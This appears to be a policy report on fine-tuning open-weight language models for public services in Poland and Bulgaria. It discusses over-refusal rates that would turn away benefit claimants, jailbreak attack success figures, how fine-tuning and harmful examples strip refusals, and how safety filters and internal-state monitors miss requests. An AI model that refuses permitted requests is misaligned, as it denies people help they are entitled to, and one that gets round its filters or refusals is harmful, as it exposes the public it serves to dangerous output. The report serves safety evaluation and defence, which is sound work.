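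The drawback was a rise in false refusals, from about 84 of the harmless prompts for Meta's 8B model to just over 500 for the PLLuM chat version. The Polish model based on Mixtral refused the most, nearly one harmless prompt in eleven. These rates probably overstate what an ordinary user would see, because the harmless prompts cover the same 14 kinds of hazard as the harmful ones and tend to sound alarming, unlike questions about registering a birth. False refusals could still be a problem for a benefits office, where people have good reasons to ask about fraud penalties, violence at home and drug treatment.

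The harmful prompts used ten techniques for getting round a model's refusals, and Meta's Llama Guard classifier judged the answers. The same project produced both the test and the safety training, and it may well have used similar attacks in each. If so, the results overstate how well the chat versions would resist an attacker using new techniques. A second test by the same team supports this concern. In that test, a judge model compared each answer with a reference answer, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-PLLuM-8B-chat both scored 0.945 out of 1 for safety. The chat version's lead over Meta's model therefore depends on the test. However, the gap between the instruct and chat versions is some 70 points in every family, which is too wide to be explained by a choice of prompts that favoured the chat versions.

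The 12B and 8x7B results also cover only the non-commercial versions. The paper gives no such figures for the openly licensed versions, which a company would need for a paid service.

### A safeguard left out

Kocoń and colleagues' lists of released models show that the consortium built the PLLuM models from Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta separately trained into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The PLLuM instruct version therefore never had Meta's refusals and could not have lost them. Read from left to right, however, the table seems to show that Polish training destroyed most of Meta's safety training and the consortium then restored it. Kocoń and colleagues encourage this misreading when they describe the developers' models in the comparison as the ones that "served as their base".

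The rise from 19.66 to 78.60 per cent is thus the difference between a model with one company's safety training and one with hardly any. To measure how far that training eroded, the team would have needed to start from Meta's chat model and test it before and after. The team did continue the pre-training of two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, but it released neither of the resulting models and reported no attack rates for them.

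As with the Thai and Nordic models, testing the finished model can't show whether a safeguard was lost or was never there. The record of which version the modifier downloaded can show this, and Kocoń and colleagues published it for PLLuM.

Meta and Mistral each offered a version trained to refuse harmful requests, but the consortium chose the versions without that training. This was defensible because long training on Polish text might have damaged the refusals anyway. It also made the consortium responsible for building new ones. Unlike most public bodies, the consortium did so, measured the result and published the comparison, including the unflattering half.

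Ordinary instruction tuning was not enough. Adversarial prompts were among the three most common categories in the consortium's handwritten instruction data, yet the instruct versions failed on most of the test. The examples may have been too few or too unlike the test prompts. So a contractor's statement that the instruction data "included safety examples" does not show that the model refuses adversarial prompts.

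### The same model in English and Polish

Meta bears some responsibility for these results. The team used a Mistral model to generate new adversarial prompts separately in English and Polish. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 0.32 per cent of the English prompts and 24.27 per cent of the Polish ones, about 76 times as many.

Meta's safety training probably works very well in English but carries over badly to Polish. The Polish prompts might also have been harder, since neither set was a translation of the other and the Polish one included typing errors, slang, dialect and switches between languages. But Mistral-Nemo-Instruct did slightly better in Polish (23.15 per cent) than in English (28.73), which would be odd if the Polish set were much harder for any model.

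The source of an agency's test questions also affects the failure rate it measures. On Do-Not-Answer, an established English set of harmful questions, the same Llama model failed on 0.74 per cent of questions in the original English and 3.51 per cent in Polish translation. A contractor could run the translated test and honestly report a failure rate below four per cent. Kocoń and colleagues suspect that attacks become less effective when translated and that developers may have trained on well-known test sets, directly or by accident. Meta is best placed to narrow the gap between languages, but a Polish agency that adopts Meta's chat model can find the gap before citizens use the model.

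### Guard, the filter outside the model

The consortium also built Guard, a filter that checks both users' messages and the model's replies. Separate classifiers screen for harmful content, erotic content and verbal aggression. A list of banned expressions catches slurs and known tricks for evading refusals, and another tool replaces names, addresses and identity numbers with placeholders.

When Guard waits for the complete answer, it can have the model revise an answer that fails a check, then check the revision before passing it on. But many chatbots display text as the model writes it. In that mode, Guard checks one sentence at a time and cuts the answer off at the first violation, though the user may already have read the earlier sentences.

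On held-out examples, the classifier for harmful content caught about 94 per cent of the harmful texts. The classifier for aggression caught only 68 per cent of the aggressive texts, and more than a third of the texts it flagged were not aggressive.

An independent ethics board wrote 1,600 items to test the whole system, 1,000 that Guard should block and 600 that it should allow. The team kept these items out of training. Kocoń and colleagues report 94 per cent accuracy on both "neutral" and "adversarial" prompts but do not define the two groups. The published figures are almost exactly consistent if the neutral prompts are the allowed items and the adversarial prompts are the forbidden ones. In that case, Guard let through about 80 of the 1,000 forbidden items and blocked about 30 of the 600 allowed ones.

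The choice of model still matters when a filter misses 8 per cent of unsafe answers. If Guard caught 92 per cent of unsafe answers from any model, the 8B instruct version with Guard would still give unsafe answers to about 6 per cent of the adversarial prompts (0.786 × 0.08), some eight times the rate of the chat version with no filter. The real figure could be higher or lower, because the prompts that draw unsafe answers from a model may also be the ones that get past a filter. Kocoń and colleagues state that Guard cut unsafe output by an order of magnitude, but they give no table of results with and without it and don't specify which PLLuM model it was filtering in the ethics test.

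### The assistant in mObywatel

The first project included a prototype assistant for public administration. The team split 1,943 documents from government websites into 8,880 passages. For each question, a search system adds up to five relevant passages to the prompt. The model must answer from those passages alone and cite them. If they contain no answer, it must say that it couldn't find one. The team reinforced this with about 24,000 training examples in which the right response to a question outside official business is to decline.

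Such a restriction blocks a good deal of harm even when the model does not recognise a request as harmful. Government websites do not explain how to forge a payslip, so an assistant that keeps to passages from them could not explain it either. The assistant may not keep to its passages when given adversarial prompts, and the published scores could mislead readers about this risk. In the team's test of answering from documents, Llama-PLLuM-70B-instruct scored 92.9 per cent for "Safety", but the same model gave unsafe answers to 70.69 per cent of the adversarial prompts. The "Safety" score measures only whether the model declines unanswerable questions and avoids swear words. The possible scores suggest that it rests on 28 checks, two of them for swearing. Both figures are correct, but a procurement officer who saw only the 92.9 per cent would overestimate the model's safety.

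Interoperable Europe's *Poland Builds Open Source AI Assistant in Mobile Citizen Application* (2025) gave the end of 2025 as the planned launch date for the public service that followed. OECD's *Virtual assistant in mObywatel* (2026), a register entry dated July, records 600,000 uses in the first two months. The assistant answers questions about public services and can link directly to those available in the app. It is designed not to give opinions or advice that requires judgement.

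The assistant has a narrower range than the prototype. Its team found official documents that were out of date and in formats that a language model handles poorly, so it restricted the assistant to sources that the Ministry of Digital Affairs controls. The team also runs the model on infrastructure it manages itself, does not link conversations to users, and removes personal data from each message in several steps.

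Users' votes on individual answers were 62 per cent positive and 38 per cent negative. For whole conversations, 44 per cent of ratings were good or very good and 44 per cent bad or very bad. The OECD entry doesn't break down the complaints, so they might reflect missing sources, wrong answers or needless refusals. The team reviews rated conversations both by hand and automatically, which should help with all three. But user votes are a poor way to find harmful compliance, because somebody who asks how to forge a payslip and gets a usable answer is likely to vote it up.

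It is unclear which row of the safety table applies to the assistant, because neither the OECD entry nor NASK's project page identifies the model version or the filter in use. NASK lists building input and output filters and supporting the mObywatel chatbot among HIVE AI's tasks, but does not say that the chatbot uses those filters. The Institute of Slavic Studies PAS's *Launch of the New PLLuM Language Models* recommends the second-generation 8B and 12B models for services that answer from documents, and the OECD entry describes the assistant's model as much smaller than general-purpose ones. A second-generation 8B or 12B model is therefore a reasonable guess, though the assistant may use another.

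It is harder to infer whether the model is an instruct or a chat version. In the first generation, the team selected the 70B instruct version for release based on tests on official documents, but elsewhere it describes its best model for this purpose as "aligned", which suggests preference training. The ministry could settle the matter in one sentence. It may have good reasons not to publish a filter's exact settings, since attackers would read them too, but those reasons hardly apply to the model's name or the results of a safety test on the finished service.

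The answer will soon matter in more offices. Rzeczpospolita's *Prawny asystent AI dla polskich urzędników* (2026) reported in August that the government was testing a PLLuM assistant for civil servants, and that the first recipients included the prime minister's chancellery, several ministries and the office that represents the state in court. Dobreprogramy's *PLLuM w NSA* (2026) reported that the ministry signed a letter of intent in October with the Supreme Administrative Court for a pilot with judges. Professional users can check the assistant's answers before acting on them, which citizens using a phone often can't do.

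### What the download pages tell other agencies

A Polish town hall that wants its own assistant can download PLLuM from the ministry. The ministry is then the town hall's model supplier, roughly as Meta is the ministry's, and the town hall may read nothing about the model except what the ministry writes on the download page.

The page for a first-generation model, *PLLuM-12B-chat-2412* from CYFRAGOVPL (the ministry's account), describes models with the "-nc and -chat suffix" as trained on human preferences and generally safer. The phrase presumably refers to the chat versions, but taken literally it also covers PLLuM-12B-nc-instruct, which gave unsafe answers to 77.61 per cent of the adversarial prompts. The page for the December 2025 generation, HIVE AI's *PLLuM*, corrects this by applying the description only to models with the chat suffix.

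Readers of both pages must work out for themselves that the instruct versions lack the safety stage, because neither page warns them. Neither gives an attack or false refusal rate. Both claim that PLLuM consistently outperforms other models on safety metrics, which is true of the chat versions in the consortium's main test but plainly false of the instruct versions. Both advise human oversight and caution in sensitive uses. In OECD's *PLLuM* (2025), the ministry also calls the model "safe, free from harmful and untrue content" without distinguishing between versions.

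In the newest generation, the instruct version has more downloads than the chat version at every size except 4B. The Ministry of Digital Affairs of Poland account, which lists 37 models, shows 722 downloads of the 12B instruct version and 533 of the chat version. The figures are 468 and 133 at 8B, and 331 and 98 at 70B. Many of these users may be researchers, or developers who plan to add their own safety training, for whom an instruct version is a sensible start. The counts don't show how many users know that the instruct versions still need that training.

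No published figures show whether the new instruct versions are as compliant as the old ones. The Institute of Slavic Studies mentions new mechanisms for safer answers, based on how people used the public PLLuM chat, but gives no test results for them. The models' origins are better documented. In Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Wzór publicznego streszczenia treści treningowych dla modeli AI ogólnego przeznaczenia* (2026), a training-data summary required by EU law, the ministry names itself as provider and traces its new 4B and 8B models to base versions from Google and Meta. For the 12B model it names only "Mistral-Nemo-12B", which could mean either Mistral's base version or its chat version.

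The following table sets out who controlled each safeguard in the models and in the mObywatel assistant.

| Safeguard | Who controlled it | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in the developers' own chat models | Meta and Mistral | Much weaker in Polish than in English for Llama 8B; absent from the released PLLuM models, which began from base versions |
| Choice of base or chat version as the starting point | First consortium, led by Wrocław University of Science and Technology | Base versions for all first-generation releases |
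| Refusals in the PLLuM chat versions | First consortium, then HIVE AI under NASK | Attack success of about 1 per cent in the first generation; no published figures for the second |
| Guard | First consortium built it; whoever runs a service decides whether to use it | About 94 per cent accuracy on 1,600 items; use in mObywatel not stated |
| Labels and warnings on the download pages | Ministry of Digital Affairs, as publisher | Chat versions described as safer; no explicit warning about instruct versions |
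| Model version and filters in the assistant | COI as implementer, with NASK's support, for the ministry | Not stated |
| Limits on the assistant's sources | The assistant's team, for the ministry | Only sources that the ministry controls |
| Removal of personal data, and self-managed servers | The assistant's team, for the ministry | Described in outline, without test results |
| Review of rated conversations | The assistant's analysts and data scientists | Manual and automatic; findings not published |

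## Whether the party that fine-tunes can keep or restore refusals

The Polish consortium had 33 annotators and tens of thousands of ranked answers to build refusals with, while the software company in the benefits example has an afternoon and a few thousand letters. It would be hard to blame the company for losing the model's refusals if keeping them required a project on the Polish scale, but much easier if a few hundred extra training examples would have been enough.

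### Adding safety examples to the training data

The simplest precaution is to mix harmful requests, paired with suitable refusals, in with the ministry's letters. Ideally the contractor would reuse the developer's safety examples, but developers seldom publish them. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) used four chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and only one, OLMo2, came with its training data.

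The team avoided this problem by having each chat model write its own safety examples before fine-tuning. The model produced risky requests on chosen topics and then answered them. The team removed duplicates and off-topic requests, used a separate classifier to find unsafe answers, and replaced those with safe ones. One in ten training examples came from this set, and the rest came from one of five English task datasets, covering mathematics, medicine and everyday reasoning.

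The table shows the average percentage of harmful answers after fine-tuning, as Fang and colleagues report it. Aegis and BeaverTails are public safety datasets.

| Safety examples added | OLMo2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 6.28 | 16.41 | 45.54 |
| Aegis | 2.53 | 3.62 | 11.78 | 12.81 |
| BeaverTails | 14.01 | 31.60 | 42.21 | 43.42 |
| The developer's own | 0.60 | not published | not published | not published |
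| Written by the model itself | 0.50 | 0.58 | 10.70 | 13.68 |

A contractor that picked BeaverTails because it is called a safety dataset would have made three of the four models much worse. The dataset probably contains too many bad answers to serve as an example of good ones. Another team, discussed below, used part of it as harmful training data.

The corrected answers mattered most. When the team only deleted Llama's unsafe answers, the fine-tuned model still gave harmful answers 4.99 per cent of the time, compared with 0.58 per cent when the team rewrote them. Adding more safety data did not always help. After mathematics training, Llama's failure rate on one set of disguised requests rose from 0.86 to 8.07 per cent when the share of safety data was raised from 10 to 30 per cent. Task accuracy usually fell by less than a percentage point, though Mistral lost about nine points on a pronoun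 test and four on medical questions.

Those results don't cover false refusals, which a benefits office would notice quickly. *DataRx* (2026) reports that three models of similar size generally refused more harmless requests when trained on safer mixtures. The wording of the safety examples can limit this. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B was trained with 1,024 safety examples. In one test, it answered 24 per cent of harmless but alarming-sounding questions when the examples only stated a refusal, and 71 per cent when they gave only the reasons for declining. Both versions complied with 3 per cent or less of the harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues had suggested that stock refusals are also easy to overwrite, which may give a contractor a second reason to avoid them.

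It also helps to include harmless questions with proper answers. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) found a good balance with 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 aimed at false refusals. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian Portuguese model, an early version of which wrongly refused some requests about helping a friend in crisis. The developers fixed this by adding more examples of helpful answers to such requests. A welfare ministry's files should contain plenty of suitable questions.

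### Constraining what fine-tuning can change

Other methods change the training procedure. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, borrowed several from continual learning, the study of how to teach a model new tasks without erasing old ones. Their best all-round method, Dark Experience Replay (DER), stores some safety prompts together with the raw scores that the safe model gave to each possible next word. Training then minimises

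task loss + λ × (current scores − stored scores)²

where λ sets how strongly the old behaviour counts. A contractor can compute the stored scores from the original chat model, but it still needs the prompts.

The team safety-trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 examples and then fine-tuned it on harmless data. After ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics, the attack success rate was 66.0 per cent. With DER it was 0.5 per cent, though accuracy on the mathematics test fell from 24.8 to 22.0 per cent. After training on programming data, the attack success rate was 46.4 per cent without DER and 0.5 per cent with it. Fine-tuning on mathematics did far more damage here than Cao and colleagues found in most models, perhaps because this model had received less safety training than a commercial developer would provide. The safeguard that DER preserved may therefore have been unusually fragile.

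Learning without Forgetting, another of the methods, requires no safety examples. It penalises differences between the model's last internal state on the task data and that of the original chat model. With harmless training data, it kept attack success between 2.1 and 4.3 per cent on the three tasks.

Alssum and colleagues also tried training data in which one example in ten was harmful. Simply mixing in safety examples held attack success to between 5.8 and 7.2 per cent. DER, a more elaborate method, held it to between 1.7 and 5.9 per cent, only a few points lower. DER also refused 9 to 16 per cent of harmless questions that looked harmful, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for Learning without Forgetting. But when the harmful share doubled to 20 per cent, attack success with Learning without Forgetting rose to 55.6 per cent.

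*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) reports a much worse result for plain mixing. With 500 safe examples added, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still scored 84.5 per cent for harmfulness on one test. The setting is labelled "P=10%", which probably means that a tenth of the original data was harmful. A ministry's letters are unlikely to contain that much harmful material, but a contractor should check them before relying on a few refusals to offset any that is there.

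A third approach protects the part of the model's internal state associated with refusal. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, leave the original weights alone and train small edits to the internal states. Before training, they compare the chat model's states to find a few directions that carry refusal. They then add a penalty proportional to

‖P(h′ − h)‖²

where h is the state before the edit, h′ is the state after it, and P keeps only the part of the change that lies along the refusal directions. The model can still change freely in other directions. A contractor needs full access to the weights and some specialist code, and the method replaces LoRA, so it isn't a setting that one can switch on in an ordinary fine-tuning tool.

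After Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with LoRA on harmless mathematics, medical questions or general instructions, it failed on 33 to 40 per cent of harmful prompts. With RefusalGuard, it failed on only 3.5 to 5.5 per cent, but its task accuracy was about two points lower. Gemma-2-2B, trained on mathematics, showed a similar gain in safety with RefusalGuard and lost almost four points of accuracy.

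RefusalGuard's reported benefit is uncertain because it depends on a loss of refusals that another team did not see. Cao and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on mathematics and medical questions, and it complied with at most 1.4 per cent of harmful requests afterwards. Longer training or different tests may explain why the results differ. Asif and Amiri do not report a false refusal rate, and in the harmless-data experiments they compare their method only with LoRA, so it is unclear whether it does better than a few hundred well-chosen safety examples.

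### Repairing a model after training

A contractor may discover the problem only when the assistant is finished. The contractor can delete the LoRA adapter, but that also removes everything the model learned from the letters. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a repair called SPECTRA that edits the weights directly.

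They first average the original chat model's internal states over harmful requests and over harmless ones. The difference between the two averages gives a candidate refusal direction, r, and the team checks that adding it makes the model refuse and removing it makes the model comply. In the fine-tuned model, they then replace a weight matrix W with

W + α r rᵀ W̃

where W̃ is the part of W that is most active on harmful requests and α sets the strength. The edit pushes the model towards refusal mainly when a request looks harmful. This fits Cao and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests, although they did not try to restore refusals themselves.

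Chhabra and colleagues tested the repair on five published models that other groups had fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B-chat and Gemma-2-9B-it for medicine, law or finance. The results varied widely. The Gemma finance model gave harmful answers to 102 of 142 finance-related requests before the repair and 10 afterwards. For the Llama finance model, the number fell only from 12 to 10. An attack that appends optimised strings of text to a request succeeded against the Llama finance model 62 per cent of the time before the repair and 47 per cent afterwards.

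Most general test scores moved by less than three points, although the Gemma finance model lost five on one reading test. False refusals rose by at most 1.3 points on 1,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, but few of those resemble a worried claimant's question about penalties for fraud. The repair requires the original chat model, sample requests and separate tuning for each model, but no training run or safety data from the contractor's field. A team that started from a base version, as PLLuM's did, has no earlier refusals to copy. The team might borrow the direction from the developer's chat version, but nobody in this study tried that.

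The more familiar repair is another round of safety training. Azmi and colleagues tried this on Sailor2-8B, the South-East Asian model that had the worst results in their tests. GPT-4o wrote safe answers to 2,014 harmful prompts in formal Indonesian, and the researchers used four fifths of these pairs for a single pass of LoRA training. They then tested the model on 500 other prompts in each of four language varieties.

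| Language variety | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Formal Indonesian | 201 | 35 |
| Colloquial Indonesian | 164 | 29 |
| Javanese | 196 | 45 |
| Sundanese | 178 | 45 |

The improvement carried over to language varieties that were not in the training data, which is encouraging for governments that serve speakers of smaller languages. Accuracy on six Indonesian benchmarks fell by at most 0.9 points. In formal Indonesian, unsafe answers to requests for help with wrongdoing fell from 39 to 1 out of 125, but unsafe answers on misinformation fell only from 33 to 15 out of 54. A few examples can teach a model to decline a request for a forged document, but they can't teach it all the facts it gets wrong.

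The test favoured the repair because the training and test prompts came from the same collection, and GPT-4o both wrote the example answers and judged the results. Azmi and colleagues did not measure false refusals. They also did not establish that earlier fine-tuning had caused Sailor2's weakness, so the experiment shows that a contractor can add missing safeguards but not that it can restore lost ones.

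The fine-tuning probably took very little computing, as did Cao and colleagues' LoRA runs on a similar number of examples. Preparing the prompts takes most of the effort because native speakers have to write or check them. Even generating drafts can be difficult. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 refused to produce some of the sensitive Indonesian prompts, so the team used another open-weight model.

### Filters around the model

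Fine-tuning the assistant doesn't change a separate filter, such as PLLuM's Guard, because the contractor doesn't train the filter. The contractor can retrain the assistant every month without rebuilding the filter, but should still test the two together.

Cao and colleagues suggest a monitor that needs less computation and reads the model's internal state at the end of a request. With a threshold set on the original chat model, it missed at most 3 per cent of harmful requests sent to versions whose refusals had weakened. It was much less reliable on requests from unfamiliar collections, catching only 27 to 51 per cent of the harmful ones even in the original models. A contractor would have to recalibrate it on questions like those the ministry receives.

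A filter protects only the service that runs it. If the ministry publishes the model for town halls to use, as Poland does, the filter won't protect a town hall's service unless the town hall installs it. An agency that releases weights therefore has a stronger reason to demand refusals in the model itself.

### What the developer could do before release

Developers could also try to make refusals last through fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues list several methods, including Vaccine, RepNoise, TAR and Booster. Broadly, the developer disturbs the model or simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training, and adjusts the weights so that refusals withstand it. Most of these methods are meant to stop people from deliberately training a model to be harmful. They should help against accidental damage too, but a developer would still have to test the model on ordinary data, in several languages,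 before promising an agency that its refusals will last.

Fine-tuning can easily remove an ordinary chat model's refusals. In Asif and Amiri's stress test, LoRA training on ten harmful examples was enough to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fail on about 70 per cent of harmful prompts. A developer can reasonably be expected to release open weights whose refusals survive fine-tuning on a few thousand harmless letters, or at least to warn that they may not. Expecting refusals that nobody can remove would be unrealistic.

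More simply, a developer can publish its safety examples, or a checked set for others to mix into their fine-tuning data. OLMo2's published data worked almost as well as examples the model wrote itself. A developer that keeps such data private has a weaker case for leaving the whole problem to the contractor.

### Whether the contractor has a reasonable precaution

The party that fine-tunes can keep or restore refusals in a chat model of about 7 to 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned in English on harmless data. If the ministry supplies 3,000 letters, about 330 added safety examples would make up 10 per cent of the training data. The contractor can generate candidates with the original model, correct the unsafe answers, add harmless questions that sound alarming, and compare the model before and after training. This is a modest amount of work for a firm that sells fine-tuning. It doesn't guarantee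 safe answers, as the results for Qwen and Mistral show, but the comparison would reveal a poor result before the public finds it.

The contractor shouldn't choose the harmless questions alone. A stricter assistant may turn away people who need help, and the ministry is better placed to decide which questions the assistant must answer. If the ministry demands a low attack success rate but sets no limit on false refusals, it is partly responsible for an assistant that refuses too much.

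There is less evidence for larger models. RefusalGuard's largest test used a model with 14 billion parameters, and only with harmful data. The harmless-data tests of mixing, continual learning and RefusalGuard used models with at most about 8 billion parameters, and SPECTRA's used at most 9 billion, although harmless training can weaken refusals in models with 32 billion. None of these experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model like the largest PLLuM, or months of continued pre-training on national text.

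For most governments, the lack of evidence on other languages is a bigger gap. The main experiments on keeping refusals during fine-tuning used English data. The Indonesian repair and the safety training of PLLuM and Amália show that teams can teach refusals in other languages, but not how many safety examples would protect an existing chat model during a short run on Polish or Greek letters. English examples might be enough, or the contractor might need examples in the language its users write. Until someone tests this, a contractor working in Greek has a fair excuse if a sensible mix of safety and task examples fails to preserve refusals, but not if it never tested the model with harmful questions in Greek.

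## Licence terms of the original developers, and Bulgaria's tax agency

Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency is giving its staff an assistant that runs on BgGPT, which INSAIT, a research institute at Sofia University, built from Google's Gemma 3. All three organisations know about one another. Google gave INSAIT computing credits for the training and has publicised BgGPT. INSAIT's announcement and download page give no figure for how reliably BgGPT refuses harmful requests, and Gemma 3's licence does not require anyone to measure this.

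### An assistant for tax officials

After a pilot, the agency extended the system to its central office and seven regional directorates. According to INSAIT, the assistant searches tax and social security rules and the agency's internal documents, and writes answers that help officials respond to citizens and businesses. It runs on in-house hardware and uses only open-weight models "such as" BgGPT, so it may use others too. The plan is to work with Information Services, the national IT integrator, to connect the assistant to the agency's internal processes, and to reach more than 7,000 daily users. Digital Watch's *Bulgaria becomes first country to deploy a national AI model* presents the approach as a possible blueprint for smaller European states.

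Suppose a shopkeeper writes to ask how to keep cash sales off the books, and an official pastes the letter into the assistant. A model with weakened refusals might draft useful tips, but the official would presumably notice before replying. The official is more likely to miss a plausible mistake about a filing deadline. Refusals would matter much more if the agency opened the assistant to taxpayers.

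Google knew about this use early on. Google DeepMind's promotional page about the previous version, *INSAIT creates leading Bulgarian-first LLM with Gemma 2*, mentions the revenue agency's pilot by name.

### What INSAIT merged and what it tested

INSAIT first continued training Gemma 3 on Bulgarian web pages. It started with 113 million documents, kept about 23 million after removing near-duplicates and low-quality text, and repeated some of those according to their quality. It then fine-tuned the model on translated, synthetic and real conversations, including questions that users of its public chat application had agreed to share.

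The resulting models were only slightly better than Google's originals. The large gains came when INSAIT merged its own fine-tuned models with Google's base and chat versions. The method that worked best was spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP. If p and q are the weights of two models, θ is the angle between them and t is the share given to the second model, the merged weights are

[sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] p + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] q

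When two models differ only slightly, this formula gives almost an ordinary average. At an angle of 10 degrees and equal shares, it multiplies each model's weights by 0.502 instead of 0.5. It treats every weight alike, so it does nothing special to preserve refusals. INSAIT's announcement does not give the shares, and only testing could show how much of the Google model's refusal behaviour remains.

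INSAIT tested BgGPT on general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, following instructions, long documents and images. In its announcement, INSAIT says that merging "improves alignment", which a procurement officer could easily take to mean safety. But the results reported there measure whether the model does what users ask, not whether it refuses harmful requests, such as a request to explain how to hide income. The download page for the largest version, INSAIT's *BgGPT-Gemma-3-27B-IT*, names Gemma 3 as the parent and shows a chart of capability scores, but it lists no safety results, known weaknesses or contact for reporting a problem.

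BgGPT may still refuse as reliably as Gemma 3 does, and INSAIT may have unpublished tests. The Portuguese results that Hawkins and colleagues got with Gemma-3-4B, the same size as the smallest BgGPT, are a reason to check. The agency could use its own hardware to put the same Bulgarian questions to BgGPT and to Google's chat model.

Recent public demands for openness from INSAIT have mostly been about money. *INSAIT не е виновен за нищо, но държавата ще го надзирава по-добре* (Николов, 2026) describes a dispute in November over the institute's spending and the value of its work, which prosecutors took up on their own initiative. On 2 December INSAIT's head, Martin Vechev, promised to publish scientific and financial reports that it had previously prepared only for its partners, and said nobody had asked for them before. The government promised to put a state representative on INSAIT's supervisory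 board, which had none. The same day, a minister announced that INSAIT would join the national programme for AI in public administration. None of these promises covers safety tests, but the new board member could ask for them.

The same article links to an earlier one with the claim in its headline that BgGPT will explain, among other things, a bomb. A published comparison of BgGPT with Google's own version could show how often BgGPT complies with such requests and whether Google's version would do the same, which a headline can't.

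### The terms on the weights

BgGPT 3.0 is subject to Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* because Google applies them to anything built on Gemma 3. Others who modify open-weight models do so under Meta's Llama licences, such as the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), or under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that many developers now use for model weights.

| | Gemma terms | Llama 3.2 licence | Apache 2.0 |
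|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | None | None | None |
| Damages the developer excludes | All, including direct damages, as far as the law allows | Lost profits and indirect, consequential or punitive damages | All, including direct damages, as far as the law allows |
| Indemnity owed to the developer | None | For any third party's claim related to the user's use or distribution | Only for claims that arise because the user gave others a warranty or accepted extra liability |
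| Prohibited-use policy | Yes; a modifier must write it into its own agreements | Yes; a modifier must pass on the licence, which includes it | None |
| Marking changes | Notice on modified files | No notice of changes; "Llama" at the start of the model's name and "Built with Llama" on display | Notice on modified files |
| Developer's right to end use | On breach; the user must delete Gemma and all derivatives | On breach; the user must delete the Llama materials | None in general; patent rights end if the user sues over patents in the work |

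All three supply the model "as is" and leave the user to decide whether it is suitable. If the ministry's benefits assistant starts explaining how to forge payslips, its contractor therefore cannot rely on any promise from the developer, even if the original model had never refused the question.

The licences differ more on who pays. Google excludes liability even for direct damages, while Meta's list of exclusions doesn't mention them, so a contractor might have a little more room to claim against Meta. But Meta also requires an indemnity, a promise to cover its losses. If a claimant sued Meta over the benefits assistant, Meta could ask the contractor to bear the cost, and also the ministry if it runs the model itself and so accepts the licence. The indemnity has no upper limit, and a ministry's lawyers should check whether public finance rules allow the ministry to give it.

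Apache 2.0 has a narrower indemnity clause. A contractor may promise the ministry that the model's refusals work, but only on its own behalf, and it must indemnify the developer against any claim that results from the promise.

### Rules on use that leave refusals unprotected

The Gemma terms and the Llama 3.2 licence restrict what people do with a model, but neither requires a modifier to keep the model's refusals, measure them or tell the next user that they are gone. Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* bans fraud, malware, the unlicensed practice of law or accounting, and "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters". A contractor who weakens refusals by training on harmless letters has made no such attempt. A modifier can also comply while starting from the base model, which has no refusals.

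Google counts any transfer of the model to a third party as distribution, so INSAIT must give the agency a copy of the terms and make the policy's restrictions enforceable in any agreement covering the model. Offering the model's functions to others online also counts as distribution, so if the agency opened the assistant to taxpayers, it would probably have to put the same restrictions in its own terms of use. A taxpayer's promise not to misuse the assistant is much weaker protection than an assistant that refuses.

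The marking duty also requires little. INSAIT can satisfy it with a notice that it modified the files, without describing the training data, the merge or the tests. Meta's naming rule probably explains why Poland's model is called Llama-PLLuM-8B, but that name identifies only the model family.

Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if it reasonably believes that someone is breaking the terms. When a model runs on the agency's own server, Google would in practice need the agency's cooperation or a court order to do this. If Google ended the agreement, the agency would have to delete both Gemma and BgGPT, and thousands of officials could lose their assistant. But Google can end it only for a breach, and accidentally weakening the model's refusals probably isn't one. Google may update Gemma, but it does not promise to fix faults or notify people who built on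 an older version.

Developers also don't enforce every term they write. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) observes that almost nobody follows the rules on displaying "Built with" labels, and expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations of its newest licence.

### Which licence the newest models carry

BgGPT's terms come from an older generation of Gemma. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced in April that the new generation would be the first Gemma under Apache 2.0, and Google DeepMind's documentation site, *Google Gemma Open Models*, still listed it as the newest in late November. If INSAIT builds its next model on Gemma 4, it will have no use policy to pass on, and Google will have no general right to make the agency delete the model. This changes little for refusals, since the old terms did not protect them either.

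Meta's terms now vary by model. In August, Davison (2026) reported in *Meta launches open AI model* that the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer carries the Apache 2.0 licence. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* notes that this drops the acceptable-use policy and the limit on large companies found in the Llama licences. In October Meta released the much larger Muse Spark Open under its own Muse Model License. According to Lambert, that licence brings back a use policy and a display rule, and requires a separate agreement from companies that deploy the model and earn more than $20 million a month. It permits internal applications, which would seem to cover an assistant for officials, but the terms would need a closer reading for a public chatbot.

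Llama 4, the last generation under the Llama name, poses a more basic problem in Europe. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* does not license its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to companies whose principal place of business is in the European Union. End users of finished products are exempt, so a Bulgarian ministry could use a product that an American firm built on such a model, but a Bulgarian firm would have no right to build it.

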